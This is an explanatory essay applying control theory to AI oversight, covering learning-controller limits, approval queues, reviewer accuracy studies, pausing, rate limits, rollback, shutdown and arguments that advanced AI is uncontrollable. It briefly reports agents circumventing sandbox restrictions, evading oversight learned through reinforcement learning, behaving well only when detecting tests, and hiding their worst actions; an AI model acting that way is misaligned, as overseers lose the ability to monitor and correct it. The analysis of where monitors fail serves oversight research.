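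This lowers the critical exponent from 4 to 3√3/2, or about 2.6. Adapting the rough calculation for θ shows why. Predicting the next response now takes two past observations, and the older one, made at a smaller state, contributes most of the error. If aₙ is the logarithm of the state, the earlier case gave aₙ₊₁ = b(aₙ − aₙ₋₁), and this one gives aₙ₊₁ = b(aₙ − aₙ₋₂). Sustained growth is possible when b is at least 4 in the first equation and at least 3√3/2 in the second.

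The kind of uncertainty matters more than its amount. If b can only be 3 or 3.1, the critical exponent is still 4 and one controller can handle both values, but if b can be anything from 3 to 3.1, no controller can handle every case. Liu proves that this difference remains however short the interval is.

Liu's example, a body moving through a fluid damper whose resistance grows as a power of the body's speed, also shows how much depends on the model. A real damper can only slow the body down, but Liu's step-by-step approximation holds the resistance constant during each step, so a large resistance can leave the body moving backwards faster than it was moving forwards. An overseer who fitted a similar model to an AI system would need to check that any explosive growth came from the system and not from the approximation.

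### Plants that switch without warning

In all these results f stays the same, so old observations remain valid. Guo's survey also covers a linear plant that switches at random between two hidden modes. The plant multiplies a deviation by A₁ in one mode and by A₂ in the other, and at each step it switches with probability q. A controller that knows these numbers, but not the current mode, can keep the mean-square deviation bounded if and only if

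(A₂ − A₁)² × q(1 − q) < 1.

The controller can tell from a large deviation which mode the plant has just been in, but not whether it is about to switch. It can therefore cancel the plant's average response, but not the spread around it. A plant that multiplies deviations by either 100 or 101 is controllable at any switching rate, while one that multiplies them by either 1 or 4 is uncontrollable if it switches between about 13 and 87 per cent of the time.

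An AI agent whose behaviour changes as its context grows may resemble the second plant. If so, the difficulty of controlling it would depend on how much its response to a correction differs between modes and how predictable the changes are. A strong response that never varies would be easier to deal with.

### Checking at intervals

Many plants change continuously while their controllers act only at intervals. Guo reports results for a plant x′ = f(x) + u, where the controller measures x every h units of time and holds its correction constant in between. The function f is unknown, except that |f(x)| is at most L|x| + c for some constant c. If Lh is below ln 4 (about 1.39), a controller exists that works for every such f. If Lh exceeds 7.53, every controller fails for some such f.

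For a deviation growing at the fastest rate allowed, L, the two figures correspond to checking every 2 doubling times and every 10.9.

Guo called the gap between them an obvious open question. *Further Results on Limitations of Sampled-Data Feedback* (Ren, Cheng and Guo, 2014) reports that Ren and Guo had since lowered the upper figure to about 4.757, or 6.9 doubling times, while the lower figure was still ln 4, or 2 doubling times. These results do not settle whether control is possible between those two figures.

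Suppose a fault might double as often as once a day and its overseers meet weekly. The time between meetings is then up to seven doubling times, which is within the original gap but above the newer limit, so no weekly rule could guarantee control of every plant in the class, even with unlimited corrections. If the plant is known, however, a predictive controller can in principle cope with any delay.

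Far more is possible if the uncertainty has a known form. *Is Data All That Matters?* (2024) considers linear plants whose matrices lie within known bounds of an estimate. It gives a set of matrix inequalities that an engineer can check by computer. If the inequalities have a solution, that solution gives a single feedback rule that stabilizes every plant within the bounds, even if measurements arrive at irregular times, as long as the gap between them never exceeds a chosen maximum.

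### Many dimensions

Xie and Guo's proof depends on the state being a single number, because the visited states then form a range with two ends. The question for plants with many interacting variables stayed open until August 2026, when Liu proved in *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems* that an exact threshold exists for every dimension d. This threshold falls towards 1 as d grows, roughly as 1 + (ln d)/(2d).

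| State variables | Threshold for L | Steps a deviation takes to double at that slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.91 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1.4 to 2.91 | 0.65 to 2.1 |
| 100 | above 1, below 1.141 | more than 5 |
| 1,000 | above 1, below 1.01975 | more than 35 |

A threshold near 1 means that feedback achieves very little. If L is below 1, the plant stays bounded with no controller, because each step shrinks large deviations. A learning controller can nearly triple the steepness that is safe without it in one dimension, but adds less than 2 per cent in a thousand dimensions.

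Liu treats the problem as a game in which an adversary responds to each correction in any way the slope limit allows. In one dimension, an escaping state can go only left or right, so the controller soon has observations on both sides. In a thousand dimensions, the adversary has many more directions, and the nearest past observation can remain far away. Liu finishes the proof by showing that one fixed function f could have produced all the adversary's responses, so the plant doesn't need to react to the controller's strategy.

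The controller in this theorem does not know f, but it observes the whole state exactly and can apply an input of any size in any direction. At or above the threshold, it still fails for some f, even with no disturbances. A weaker controller facing the same class of plants could not do better. The impossibility therefore carries over to overseers with partial information and limited powers, but the guarantee below the threshold does not.

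The thresholds in the table are for a controller that must handle every possible interaction among the variables, so the bottom row does not necessarily apply to a language model just because it has thousands of activations or more. If a thousand variables are known not to affect one another, the controller can treat them as a thousand separate plants, each with a threshold of 2.91. If the behaviour of all but one variable is known, and the remaining one is known to respond only to itself, the problem is again one-dimensional. The relevant number is therefore how many variables can amplify one another's deviations in ways the overseer does not understand, which may be much smaller than the number of activations.

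### The cost of learning while controlling

Even where control is possible, learning takes time. Raginsky (2010), in *Divergence-Based Characterization of Fundamental Limitations of Adaptive Dynamical Systems*, relates three quantities: how many distinguishable plants the controller has to consider at the start, how much information it gathers while controlling, and how uncertain it remains. For N candidate plants,

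log₂ N × (probability of identifying the right one, in the worst case) ≤ bits gathered + 1.

With 1,024 candidates, for instance, picking the right one 90 per cent of the time requires at least 8 bits of information. If each step yields at most a tenth of a bit, the controller needs at least 80 steps, whatever it does.

Raginsky applies this to a linear plant with n variables, an unknown matrix and Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each variable. The matrix never enlarges a deviation, so nothing runs away, and the only question is how soon the controller performs almost as well as one that knows the matrix. Bringing the average excess in squared error below ε takes a time of at least the order of

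(n²σ²/ε) × ln(1/ε).

This minimum grows with n² because the matrix has n² entries to learn, so going from 10 variables to 1,000 multiplies it by 10,000. The result assumes that the controller keeps the state moving enough in every direction to reveal the whole matrix.

That assumption points to a conflict that control engineers call the *dual effect*. A correction steers the plant and also determines what the controller can learn about it. In Raginsky's proof, the information gained at each step, measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each), is at most the squared excess error divided by 2σ². A controller with very little excess error therefore learns almost nothing more about the plant.

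The overseers of an AI agent face a similar choice. If they confine it to routine tasks, it may behave well, but they will learn little about how it would respond to an unusual instruction or a correction in the middle of a long task. They can learn more by deliberately creating such situations in tests, provided that the agent behaves the same way outside them. Overseers can run these tests on a copy of the agent, whereas Raginsky's controller has to learn from the plant it controls.

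### How far the results reach

These theorems fit AI oversight better than Bode's integral does, because they allow a nonlinear plant and a controller that learns. Like the causal versions of the waterbed effect, they cover every rule the controller could follow, including a neural network. But the impossibility results for an unknown f concern the worst function in a very large class, and real plants may be nothing like that function.

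The thresholds also concern growth without limit. Xie and Guo point out that bounded functions have an L of zero, which makes stability trivial. The share of agents that cheated in Vaid's networks is always bounded, so the thresholds don't apply to it, even though every agent could be cheating. For such a plant, it is more useful to ask how small the controller can keep the deviation, which depends on both L and the size of the jumps that A allows.

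An overseer can sometimes impose a bound, such as a £100 spending limit, that prevents an agent from running up an unlimited loss, whatever function describes its behaviour. Restricting the agent's tasks may also keep it in a region where its responses are gentler or where the overseer has seen many similar cases. The theorems also leave out resets. Their controller can only add a correction to whatever the plant does next, so it can't return a runaway state to an earlier, known value without predicting f where f is least certain.

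In other respects, the theorems may overstate what feedback can control. They assume a fixed f, so a response observed in one state remains a guide to how the system will respond in that state later. If an agent learns from corrections, either its memory must be counted as part of the state, which adds dimensions, or f changes and old observations become outdated. In *Feedback and Uncertainty*, the slides of a lecture to control engineers, Guo (2019) adds that future "intelligent" engineering systems "may have their own objectives to pursue", and that such systems may fall outside the traditional framework of control or game theory.

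### Measuring steepness in an AI system

Before applying a threshold, an overseer would have to choose the state variables and a way to measure distance between states. The choice of units does not affect L when there is only one variable, but when there are several and one affects another, counting losses in pence instead of pounds can change L.

The overseer would then need to estimate L over one correction interval. It could start two copies of a system from different states, give both the same correction, and compare them when the next correction is due. Suppose a team of agents maintains a database. One copy starts with 10 wrong entries and the other with 50, and a day later they have 25 and 145. The difference has grown from 40 to 120, a factor of 3, which is above the one-dimensional threshold of 2.91. But a single pair proves little, because A allows for a jump of any fixed size.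 To show that L is about 3, the factor would have to stay near 3 as the starting states moved further apart.

Such tests can give a lower bound on L but cannot give an upper bound, because an untested pair might diverge faster. With many variables, randomly chosen pairs could easily miss the direction of fastest divergence. An upper bound has to come from knowledge of the system, such as a known cap on how many entries an agent can change in a day.

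A high measured slope would not show that the system is uncontrollable. The overseer would also have learned something about f from the tests that measured the slope, and the thresholds apply only to what remains unknown. If the overseer can predict most of the response, the relevant L is the steepness of the prediction error. Suppose a forecast of tomorrow's wrong entries is off by at most 20 per cent of today's number, plus a constant. If the overseer corrects as many entries as the forecast predicts, the number left will be at most 20 per cent of today's, plus that constant. The number would therefore stay bounded even if it would triple every day without correction, provided that the overseer could make corrections that large.

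## Approval, pausing and rollback as ways to change the loop

Software can often stop while an overseer decides what to do, but an aircraft must keep flying while its flight computer calculates a response. An overseer can make an agent wait, halt a training run, restore yesterday's files or switch the system off. These interventions change the loop itself, so some of the limits derived for a plant that never stops moving no longer apply. Other limits remain, and every intervention has drawbacks.

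### Approval before the effect

For the actions it covers, gating removes the limits set by delay and authority. While an action is waiting for approval, any deviation it would cause has not started, so the deviation cannot grow exponentially during the delay and nobody needs the power to reverse it.

The limits on observation remain, because the reviewer has to recognize a harmful request, and harm can be spread over several requests. An agent might ask to copy a customer list into a shared folder, and an hour later ask to make that folder public. A reviewer who sees the requests one at a time could reasonably approve both. Circumstances can also change between approval and action. A folder that was a spare copy when the reviewer looked may be the only copy by the time the agent deletes it.

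Requiring approval works badly where waiting does harm. Suppose an agent's job is to lock compromised accounts, and each approval takes an hour. That hour adds to the delay in the loop that corrects for the attack. If compromised accounts double every ten minutes, there will be 64 times as many by the time the first lock takes effect. It would be better to let this agent lock accounts immediately and review the locks later, since staff can easily unlock an account locked by mistake.

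### From delay to queue

When actions must wait for approval, a slow reviewer causes a backlog instead of letting deviations grow unchecked. The simplest model has one reviewer who takes requests in order. Requests arrive randomly at an average rate of *a* per hour. The reviewer can complete an average of *m* per hour, and review times vary randomly.

Let Pₙ be the probability that n requests are waiting or under review. In the long run the number must rise from n to n + 1 as often as it falls back, so aPₙ = mPₙ₊₁. Each probability is therefore a/m times the one before it, which gives an average of a/(m − a) requests in the system. Since a requests arrive per hour, each spends an average of

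1/(m − a) hours

in the system, including its own review. For a reviewer who can complete 30 reviews an hour, this gives:

| Requests per hour | Average number waiting or under review | Average time until a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 4 minutes |
| 27 | 9 | 20 minutes |
| 29 | 29 | 1 hour |
| 29.9 | 299 | 10 hours |
| 30 or more | grows without bound | grows without bound |

At 27 requests an hour, the reviewer is idle a tenth of the time, yet a decision takes 20 minutes, ten times as long as the review itself. This happens because requests arrive in bunches, and the reviewer can't use idle time to review requests that haven't arrived yet. If the agents all started work at nine o'clock, their requests would bunch more than the model assumes and wait longer.

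An overloaded queue is easier to bring back under control than an unstable plant. At 33 requests an hour, the backlog grows by three an hour and reaches about 24 by the end of an eight-hour day, which the reviewer can clear with 48 minutes of overtime. Adding capacity also helps far more than it did against exponential growth. At 29 requests an hour, adding a second reviewer to the same queue cuts the average time a request takes from an hour to 2.6 minutes.

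The backlog may also limit itself, because an agent that is waiting for approval usually sends no new requests. Suppose the same reviewer serves a hundred agents that each need one approval per hour of work. The reviewer can approve only 30 requests an hour, so each agent spends at least 2 hours 20 minutes waiting for every hour it works. The backlog doesn't grow without limit, but the company gets only thirty agents' worth of work from a hundred agents.

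*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer. When requests exceed it, the operator should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Automated rules can also decide low-risk, reversible requests and leave the rest to people.

Reviewers could instead work faster, which raises m in the formula and shortens the queue, but m includes wrong decisions as well as right ones. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that very frequent or time-pressured requests can make reviews worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

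### How much people review and what they catch

Many companies already let their agents take only a few steps on their own. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners about agents in production or pilot use. Of the 60 systems with data on this point, 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent for fewer than five. Waiting for a person was often acceptable, since 66 per cent of systems could take minutes or longer to respond. The survey ran from July to October 2025 and drew partly on the researchers' own networks. Agents can now work alone for much longer, so the figures may already be out of date.

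A company that cannot review everything has to choose what to review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much review is needed to meet a reliability target. They gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence, and answers with confidence below a threshold would go to a clinician. The researchers chose each threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half.

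Working alone, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on the first half, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. To meet a target of 76 per cent with statistical confidence, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6 per cent, because Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its mistakes. With 1,000 cases a day and a reviewer who completes 30 an hour, review would take about 13 hours a day for GPT-5.4 and 10 for Sonnet 5. At a target of 85 per cent, every system needed review of more than 90 per cent of cases.

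No clinician reviewed any of these answers. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90 per cent of the time, so no threshold could achieve more than 90 per cent reliability. If reviewers were right less than about 80 per cent of the time, GPT-5.4 would miss the 76 per cent target at its chosen threshold. The method also relies on the agent's own confidence, so wrong answers given with high confidence avoid review.

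An experiment with real reviewers suggests that 90 per cent is optimistic, at least for faults that are hard to see. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people, mostly with intermediate Python skills, to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that passed the checks in two. In one such defect, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

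Of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result, participants handed in 43 with the defect still there. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did more than the compulsory check, but often this meant rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. A relevant test produced evidence of the defect in only 35 tasks, and in five of those the participant misread the evidence.

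Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairs, so the figures do not prove that slower review catches more defects. If it does, careful review would delay decisions. With five requests an hour, the queue formula gives an average time from request to decision of 11 minutes for a reviewer who takes 5.8 minutes per request, and 108 minutes for one who takes 10.8.

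Vigilance also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from just six people. Long runs of correct output are normal in real work, though people might also try harder with their own products than in a laboratory, where one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes.

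Participants' success rate on silent defects rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35 after they saw their results from the first three tasks. Feedback may have helped, although practice could explain part of the gain. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests slipping known bad outputs into the stream of requests to measure how many the reviewers catch, a number that Chatrath and colleagues had to assume.

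Oversight is also hard outside code review. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people supervising agents that operate a computer missed small errors with important effects. On one task, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong result despite the supervision.

### Pausing between training rounds

A fault that training makes worse grows only while training runs. Suppose a fault doubles with each day of training, and the developers meet weekly to judge the model. If training continues between meetings, the fault grows 128-fold from one meeting to the next. If they train for one day and then pause until the meeting, it only doubles, however long they wait.

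Pausing between rounds, which Beren Millidge has proposed, therefore removes the exponential penalty for delay from the retraining loop. It also keeps the plant fixed. The weights that the developers test on Monday are the same weights they decide about on Friday, so their observations stay current. If they save the weights before each round, they can also discard a bad round.

A pause gives people more time to examine a model but does not make its internal workings easier to observe. If a model behaves well because it detects signs of a test, it can pass as easily after a month's pause as after an hour's. Pausing also stops only the training run, while deployed versions, attackers and other developers continue to act. It leaves equipment idle and delays the release, which a company may find hard to accept if its rivals keep training.

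### Limits on rate and permission

A rate limit caps how much an agent can do in a given time. If the operator's computers are set to run no more than 20 agents, a faulty agent that keeps starting copies of itself cannot multiply beyond 20.

Rate limits can also remove the point of no return. If the cap on an agent's changes stays below the rate at which overseers can repair them, overseers who start late can still catch up. Suppose an agent can change at most 50 records a day and staff can repair 100. If the agent corrupts every record it changes and nobody notices for a week, 350 records are wrong. Once staff start repairing them, the backlog shrinks by at least 50 records a day, so they clear it within another week even if the agent keeps corrupting records.

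A permission limit makes certain actions impossible. Like the tortoise's shell in Ashby's example, it works without anyone observing anything. Such limits are common among the companies Pan and colleagues interviewed. One agent that investigates software outages can write reports for engineers but cannot change the running service. Other teams let agents write code only in a sandbox, and automatic checks run before the code is released.

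Both kinds of limit depend on someone foreseeing what needs to be capped. A cap of 50 records a day gives little protection if one of the 50 holds the administrator's password. Limits also block good work along with bad. At 50 a day, an agent would need 55 years to update a million records.

Some agents work around restrictions, as Claude Mythos 5 often did in Anthropic's weakened sandbox. An agent that finds another user's password gains that user's permissions and is no longer held to the limits on its own account. An instruction not to do this is only input to the model, which may not follow it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats minimizing an agent's privileges as a job for software outside the model. It also lists evasion of oversight as a risk of training agents by reinforcement learning. If training rewards finished tasks, an agent may learn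 to get around restrictions that prevent it from finishing them.

### Rollback

Rollback restores a saved earlier state, such as last night's copy of a database. It returns many different states to the same saved one, so it works however large the deviation is, and the overseer does not need to know exactly what went wrong. For the part of the system that the saved copy covers, rollback removes the limit on authority and much of the need to predict how an unknown plant will behave.

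Rollback still requires the overseer to notice the fault and find a copy made before it began. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and discovers a fault after 81 days, every backup may contain it. Rollback also discards the good work done since the copy was made. Errors in agents' tasks tend to start early, so a clean copy may contain little finished work.

Wang and colleagues also found that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. To get a different result in those runs, an overseer would also have to change something else, such as the instructions.

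A rollback does not undo effects outside the saved state. Restoring the memory of the agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" would have left the account renamed and the misdirected message sent. A restored agent can also add to the damage, because it no longer has a record of what it did and may make the same payment twice. Conventional software guards against this by attaching a key to each request, so the recipient can ignore a repeat. But an agent writes the request anew each time, so the new version may not match the old key.

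Rollback cannot undo some effects because there is no saved state to restore. An operator can delete its own copy of a document that an agent published, but not the copies other people have downloaded. The same applies to a model whose weights are public.

### Shutdown

Shutdown stops everything a system does, and overseers can use it without understanding why the system went wrong. They don't have to choose among corrections, but they still have to decide when to shut the system down, and the exponential growth continues until they do. Shutdown doesn't undo earlier damage or stop copies running on someone else's computers.

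Stopping an AI system can itself cause harm. If an agent is moving a company's orders from one database to another, a sudden stop may leave some orders in both and some in neither. A hospital that relies on an AI system to assign ambulances cannot safely switch it off unless something else can assign them. The operator of such a system needs a fallback, such as a simpler program or a trained dispatcher, and has to keep it ready even when it goes unused for months.

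*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says that reviewers need authority to stop agents or reverse their actions. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Requiring three managers' signatures for a shutdown also adds delay, during which the fault may grow.

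### Raising caution after each loss

Each of these tools requires choosing how cautious to be, for example how much of an agent's work to block. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for adjusting caution based on experience, with a guarantee that requires no model of the plant.

At each step t the overseer acts with caution cₜ and then observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 (no harm) and 1 (the worst that counts). If ε is the average loss the overseer is willing to accept and η sets the speed of adjustment, the rule is

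cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + η(ℓₜ − ε).

With ε at 0.01 and η at 0.1, each full loss raises caution by 0.099 and each harmless step lowers it by 0.001. Cancelling one loss takes 99 harmless steps, so losses settle at no more than about one step in a hundred. Caution is a running sum of past errors, which makes the rule a form of the integrator that lets a cruise control eliminate its remaining speed error on a slope.

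The guarantee needs one substantial assumption, that the system is *eventually safe*. There must be some level of caution, c_safe, such that if caution stays at or above it for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most ε, whatever else happens. Using K steps rather than one allows for momentum, since a robot may need several steps to change course.

The proof is short. Adding up the rule over t steps gives

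average loss = ε + (cₜ₊₁ − c₁)/(ηt).

Caution can never rise above c_safe + Kη. It climbs by at most η per step, and once it has spent K steps above c_safe, the losses over those steps have been too small to push it up any further. The average loss is therefore at most

ε + ((c_safe − c₁)/η + K)/t,

provided that caution does not start more than η above c_safe and at least K steps have passed. The second term shrinks towards zero as t grows.

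Suppose caution runs from 0, where an agent acts freely, to 1, where the overseer blocks everything and no losses occur. If caution starts at 0 and K = 1, the extra term is 11/t with the numbers above. The overseer can then be sure that there will be at most 21 losses in the first 1,000 actions and at most 111 in the first 10,000.

This holds for any sequence of events, even one chosen by an adversary. It avoids the impossibility results for unknown plants because each loss has a fixed maximum and enough caution stops the losses. The same conditions limit the effect of delay in discovering losses. Overman and Bayati (2026) prove in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that if every loss is discovered within D steps, the delay adds only a term of order D/t, which vanishes over time.

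Some losses are never observed, often because nobody has time to follow up every decision. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) addresses this in a related method for setting the range of a model's predictions. The method randomly selects which predictions to follow up and for how long, then gives more weight to losses that were less likely to be observed. A loss with a one-in-four chance of being observed would count four times. Following each case for longer provides more feedback but leaves less capacity to follow others, so this too is partly a queueing problem.

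That weighting works only if the overseer knows the chance of seeing a loss. If reviewers notice 40 per cent of losses and the rule treats the rest as harmless, the rule can hold the rate of noticed losses at 1 per cent while the true rate is 2.5 per cent. An agent that hides its worst actions would make the gap larger.

The assumption of eventual safety can also fail. Blocking every action is unsafe if the agent runs a ventilator, and impossible if the agent can get around the block. A copy of the agent outside the operator's reach continues to cause losses at any level of caution.

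Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee covers only an average. Lekeufack and colleagues tested their rule on a simulated robot crossing a public space among pedestrians. The target was an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. A robot that spent half its time four metres away and half touching someone would meet that target. The simulated robot avoided collisions when its caution adjusted quickly enough, but it hit people when η was close to zero.

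One catastrophe in 10,000 steps, counted as a total loss, adds only 0.0001 to the average loss, well within a target of 0.01. Making the scale steeper, so that only a catastrophe counts as 1, does not help, because the rule raises caution only after a loss. Any target above zero also lets caution fall during a long harmless period, so caution may be low when a rare disaster happens. Protection against the first catastrophic loss has to be in place beforehand, such as never giving the agent a particular permission.

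## Arguments that AI cannot be controlled, and the replies

Each limit described so far applies to a particular kind of feedback loop. Some writers argue that no method can control a sufficiently advanced AI. Others argue that feedback makes the problem easier than it looks. Both camps appeal to control theory, but they do not all mean the same thing by "control".

### Yampolskiy's argument

Yampolskiy asks how people could stay safely in control of a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, which he considers the worst case, while still benefiting from it. To distinguish four kinds of control, he imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under *explicit* control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under *implicit* control, it stops at the first safe place. Under *aligned* control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to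 the next rest stop. Under *delegated* control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym, because it has worked out that exercise would do them good.

His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI under explicit control carries out harmful orders along with good ones, and some orders, such as "Disobey!", are impossible to obey.
2. An AI under delegated control may protect people, but it makes the decisions and they do not.
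3. Implicit and aligned control are compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control.
4. Theorems from many fields show that parts of the control problem have no solution.
5. When a failure could end humanity, partial safety is not enough.
6. Therefore people cannot fully control an advanced AI and also be safe.

To support the second premise, Yampolskiy says a superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours, since otherwise it would not be very useful. But a doctor can want exactly what the patient wants and still be useful, because the doctor knows more medicine.

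The fourth premise rests on several theorems. Those of Ashby and of Touchette and Lloyd, discussed earlier, limit particular controllers but do not show that an overseer must be as complex as the plant. The table lists some of the others, along with the "Disobey!" paradox.

| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| The order "Disobey!" | Obeying every order anyone could give | Obeying every order that does not contradict itself |
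| Ashby on error-driven regulators | Zero error, if the error is the controller's only source of information | A small error |
| Rice's theorem | A test that decides correctly, for every program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour | Proofs about a program designed for checking, or a test that sometimes answers "don't know" |
| Wolpert on physical devices | A general-purpose control device that works perfectly in all situations | A device that usually works |
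| Arrow's theorem on voting | A way of combining everyone's rankings that meets a short list of reasonable conditions | Setting goals by a rule that breaks one of the conditions |

Arrow's theorem is about choosing the setpoint, and the others are about the controller's ability to reach or verify it. Each rules out some kind of perfection.

Ashby showed that a regulator cannot be completely efficient if it detects disturbances only through the error they cause, because holding the error at exactly zero would leave it with no information about the disturbances it has to counter. The remaining error can still be small enough to matter little. The cruise control described at the start detected a slope only by losing speed, yet it removed about 99 per cent of the loss.

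Yampolskiy concedes that Rice's theorem would not stop developers from designing an AI that they could check, but he doubts that they will. He writes that a top machine learning conference might draw 10,000 people, and its safety workshop about 100. Even if the safety researchers were ten times as productive as the others, he gives them at most a 9 per cent chance of building the first general AI. That leaves a 91 per cent chance of an AI built without safety in mind, to which he thinks Rice's theorem would in effect apply. This estimate assumes that everyone outside the workshop ignores safety, and it is a forecast of who will build the system rather than a limit on control.

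### Perfect and adequate control

The conclusion therefore depends on the fifth premise. Yampolskiy claims only that nobody can have both safety and control with "100% certainty", and adds that for existential impacts "there is no such thing as partial safety". That is hard to reconcile with his view that a compromise, in which people give up some of an AI's capability to keep some control, could be very beneficial with "only a limited degree of risk". A theorem that rules out certainty does not distinguish a one-in-a-million chance of disaster from an even chance, and most people would treat those very differently.

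A better defence of the premise is that risk accumulates over time. A 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year adds up to 63 per cent over a century, and the total approaches certainty if the annual risk never falls. But the annual risk does not have to be zero to prevent this. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves every decade, the total never exceeds about 18 per cent. Adequate control over a very long period therefore requires an annual risk that starts low and keeps falling fast enough.

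The results in the table support the conclusion that nobody can promise complete safety, but none of them gives an annual risk or shows that the risk cannot fall. Someone who thinks any avoidable chance of extinction is too high could reasonably refuse to build a superintelligence because of that conclusion alone, but anyone willing to accept a small chance needs an estimate, which impossibility theorems do not provide.

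### Ellen and Landry's argument

In *The Control Problem* (2023), Remmelt Ellen sets out an argument that Ellen credits to a mentor, Forrest Landry. The controller in it is the AI itself, which tries to keep its own effects on the world within the range that people can survive. The AI is also of a special kind, which Ellen calls "self-sufficient learning machinery". It runs, repairs and manufactures its own parts without any help from people. The argument has five steps:

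1. To keep its effects safe, the AI must detect conditions in the world, model them, simulate what will happen, compare the result with its goals, and correct the difference.
2. Each of these operations misses something, and the losses multiply, so most of the AI's effects escape control.
3. Some of the effects that escape help the parts that caused them to survive or multiply. Over time, those parts become more common.
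4. Machines thrive in conditions that kill people. Making silicon chips, for example, requires temperatures above 1,400°C.
5. Therefore the machinery eventually makes the Earth uninhabitable, whatever values it started with.

Ellen calls the process in steps 3 to 5 *substrate-needs convergence*. It resembles natural selection and does not require the AI to want anything harmful. Landry estimates that the process would take less than 500 years. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from such an AI is not to build it.

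### Whether losses multiply

Ellen's multiplication is right for a single pass around the loop. If each of the five operations handles 90 per cent of the effects that matter, and their failures are independent, one pass corrects 0.9⁵ of the effects, or 59 per cent, and misses 41 per cent.

But a feedback loop repeats, and each pass measures the deviation left by the previous one. If each pass removes 59 per cent of a deviation, 41 per cent remains after one pass, 17 per cent after two and about 1 per cent after five. New errors keep arriving, but they do not accumulate without limit. If one unit of error arrives before each pass, the total settles at about 1.7 units. Even if the existing deviation doubled between passes, the total would settle at about 5.5 units. It would grow without limit only if the deviation grew more than about 2.4-fold between passes.

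This calculation assumes that every pass has a fresh chance to catch the same deviation. If 41 per cent of the effects are of kinds the AI can never detect, more passes will not catch them. These effects are hidden parts of the state, and are harmless in the long run only if they die away by themselves, as waste heat from one computer does but a program that copies itself does not.

The argument therefore rests on the third step, that some hidden effects grow. Ellen adds in a footnote that error correction makes this worse, because it removes the harmful variants it can detect and leaves the undetectable ones to spread. That is a reasonable worry, and bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in a similar way. But the final stage of the process would be easy to detect. The lethal conditions Ellen mentions include extreme temperatures, low oxygen, lack of water and toxic chemicals, all of which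 ordinary instruments can measure. Once the changes became measurable, the AI would have to correct them in time and with enough power, so the limits on delay and authority would apply. Ellen replies that machines would also need "innumerable other conditions" beyond the reach of any built-in correction, but does not identify one that would kill people without first becoming detectable.

### What a proof would need

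Ellen does not present the essay as a proof, and says in it that "No formal reasoning is included". In *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, Ellen says the research programme has to establish theoretical limits that apply to every method of controlling such an AI, identify a process that leads to unsafe conditions and cannot be controlled because of those limits, and show that this process contradicts long-term safety. "Long term" here means over a thousand years in practice, while *Limits to Control*, another outline of the programme, puts it at hundreds of years.

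The first part is the furthest from complete. Ellen lists many possible limits, but mostly as questions, such as how much information an AI loses when it compresses its sensor readings. Ellen also recognises that every method of control is incomplete, and that what matters is whether the possible control exceeds the necessary control. A proof would therefore need a lower bound on how much escapes control and an upper bound on how much of that people can survive, in the same units, but the essay estimates neither.

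The proof would also have to cover every possible design. Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who warns that a single counterexample refutes a claim about all possible minds.

Ellen distinguishes a weaker claim, that nobody can guarantee by any means that the chance of extinction stays below some reasonable figure. This could be true even if the actual chance were tiny. Ellen regards the lack of a guarantee as reason enough not to build the machinery, under the precautionary principle.

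### Ellen's exchanges with readers

One reader asked why parents can toilet-train a child if nobody could train a machine civilization to stay off the Earth. Ellen answered that children depend on adults and have evolved to listen to them, that one child's lapse does little harm, and that almost every machine would have to comply. The reader replied that alignment research aims to supply by design what evolution supplied to children. The reader also cited India's sacred cows as an example of lasting self-restraint by a more intelligent species. Ellen objected that 4,000 years is short on the timescale of human evolution, and that cows need almost the same environment as people.

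The reader then asked, more importantly, what makes it impossible for an intelligent system to manage the pressures on it in our world. The reader argued that success seems to depend on the system and its world, and that a system would surely succeed in some toy worlds. Ellen answered that a system can control only a tiny portion of its effects, and that this portion shrinks as the system gains components, but this mostly restates the disputed premise.

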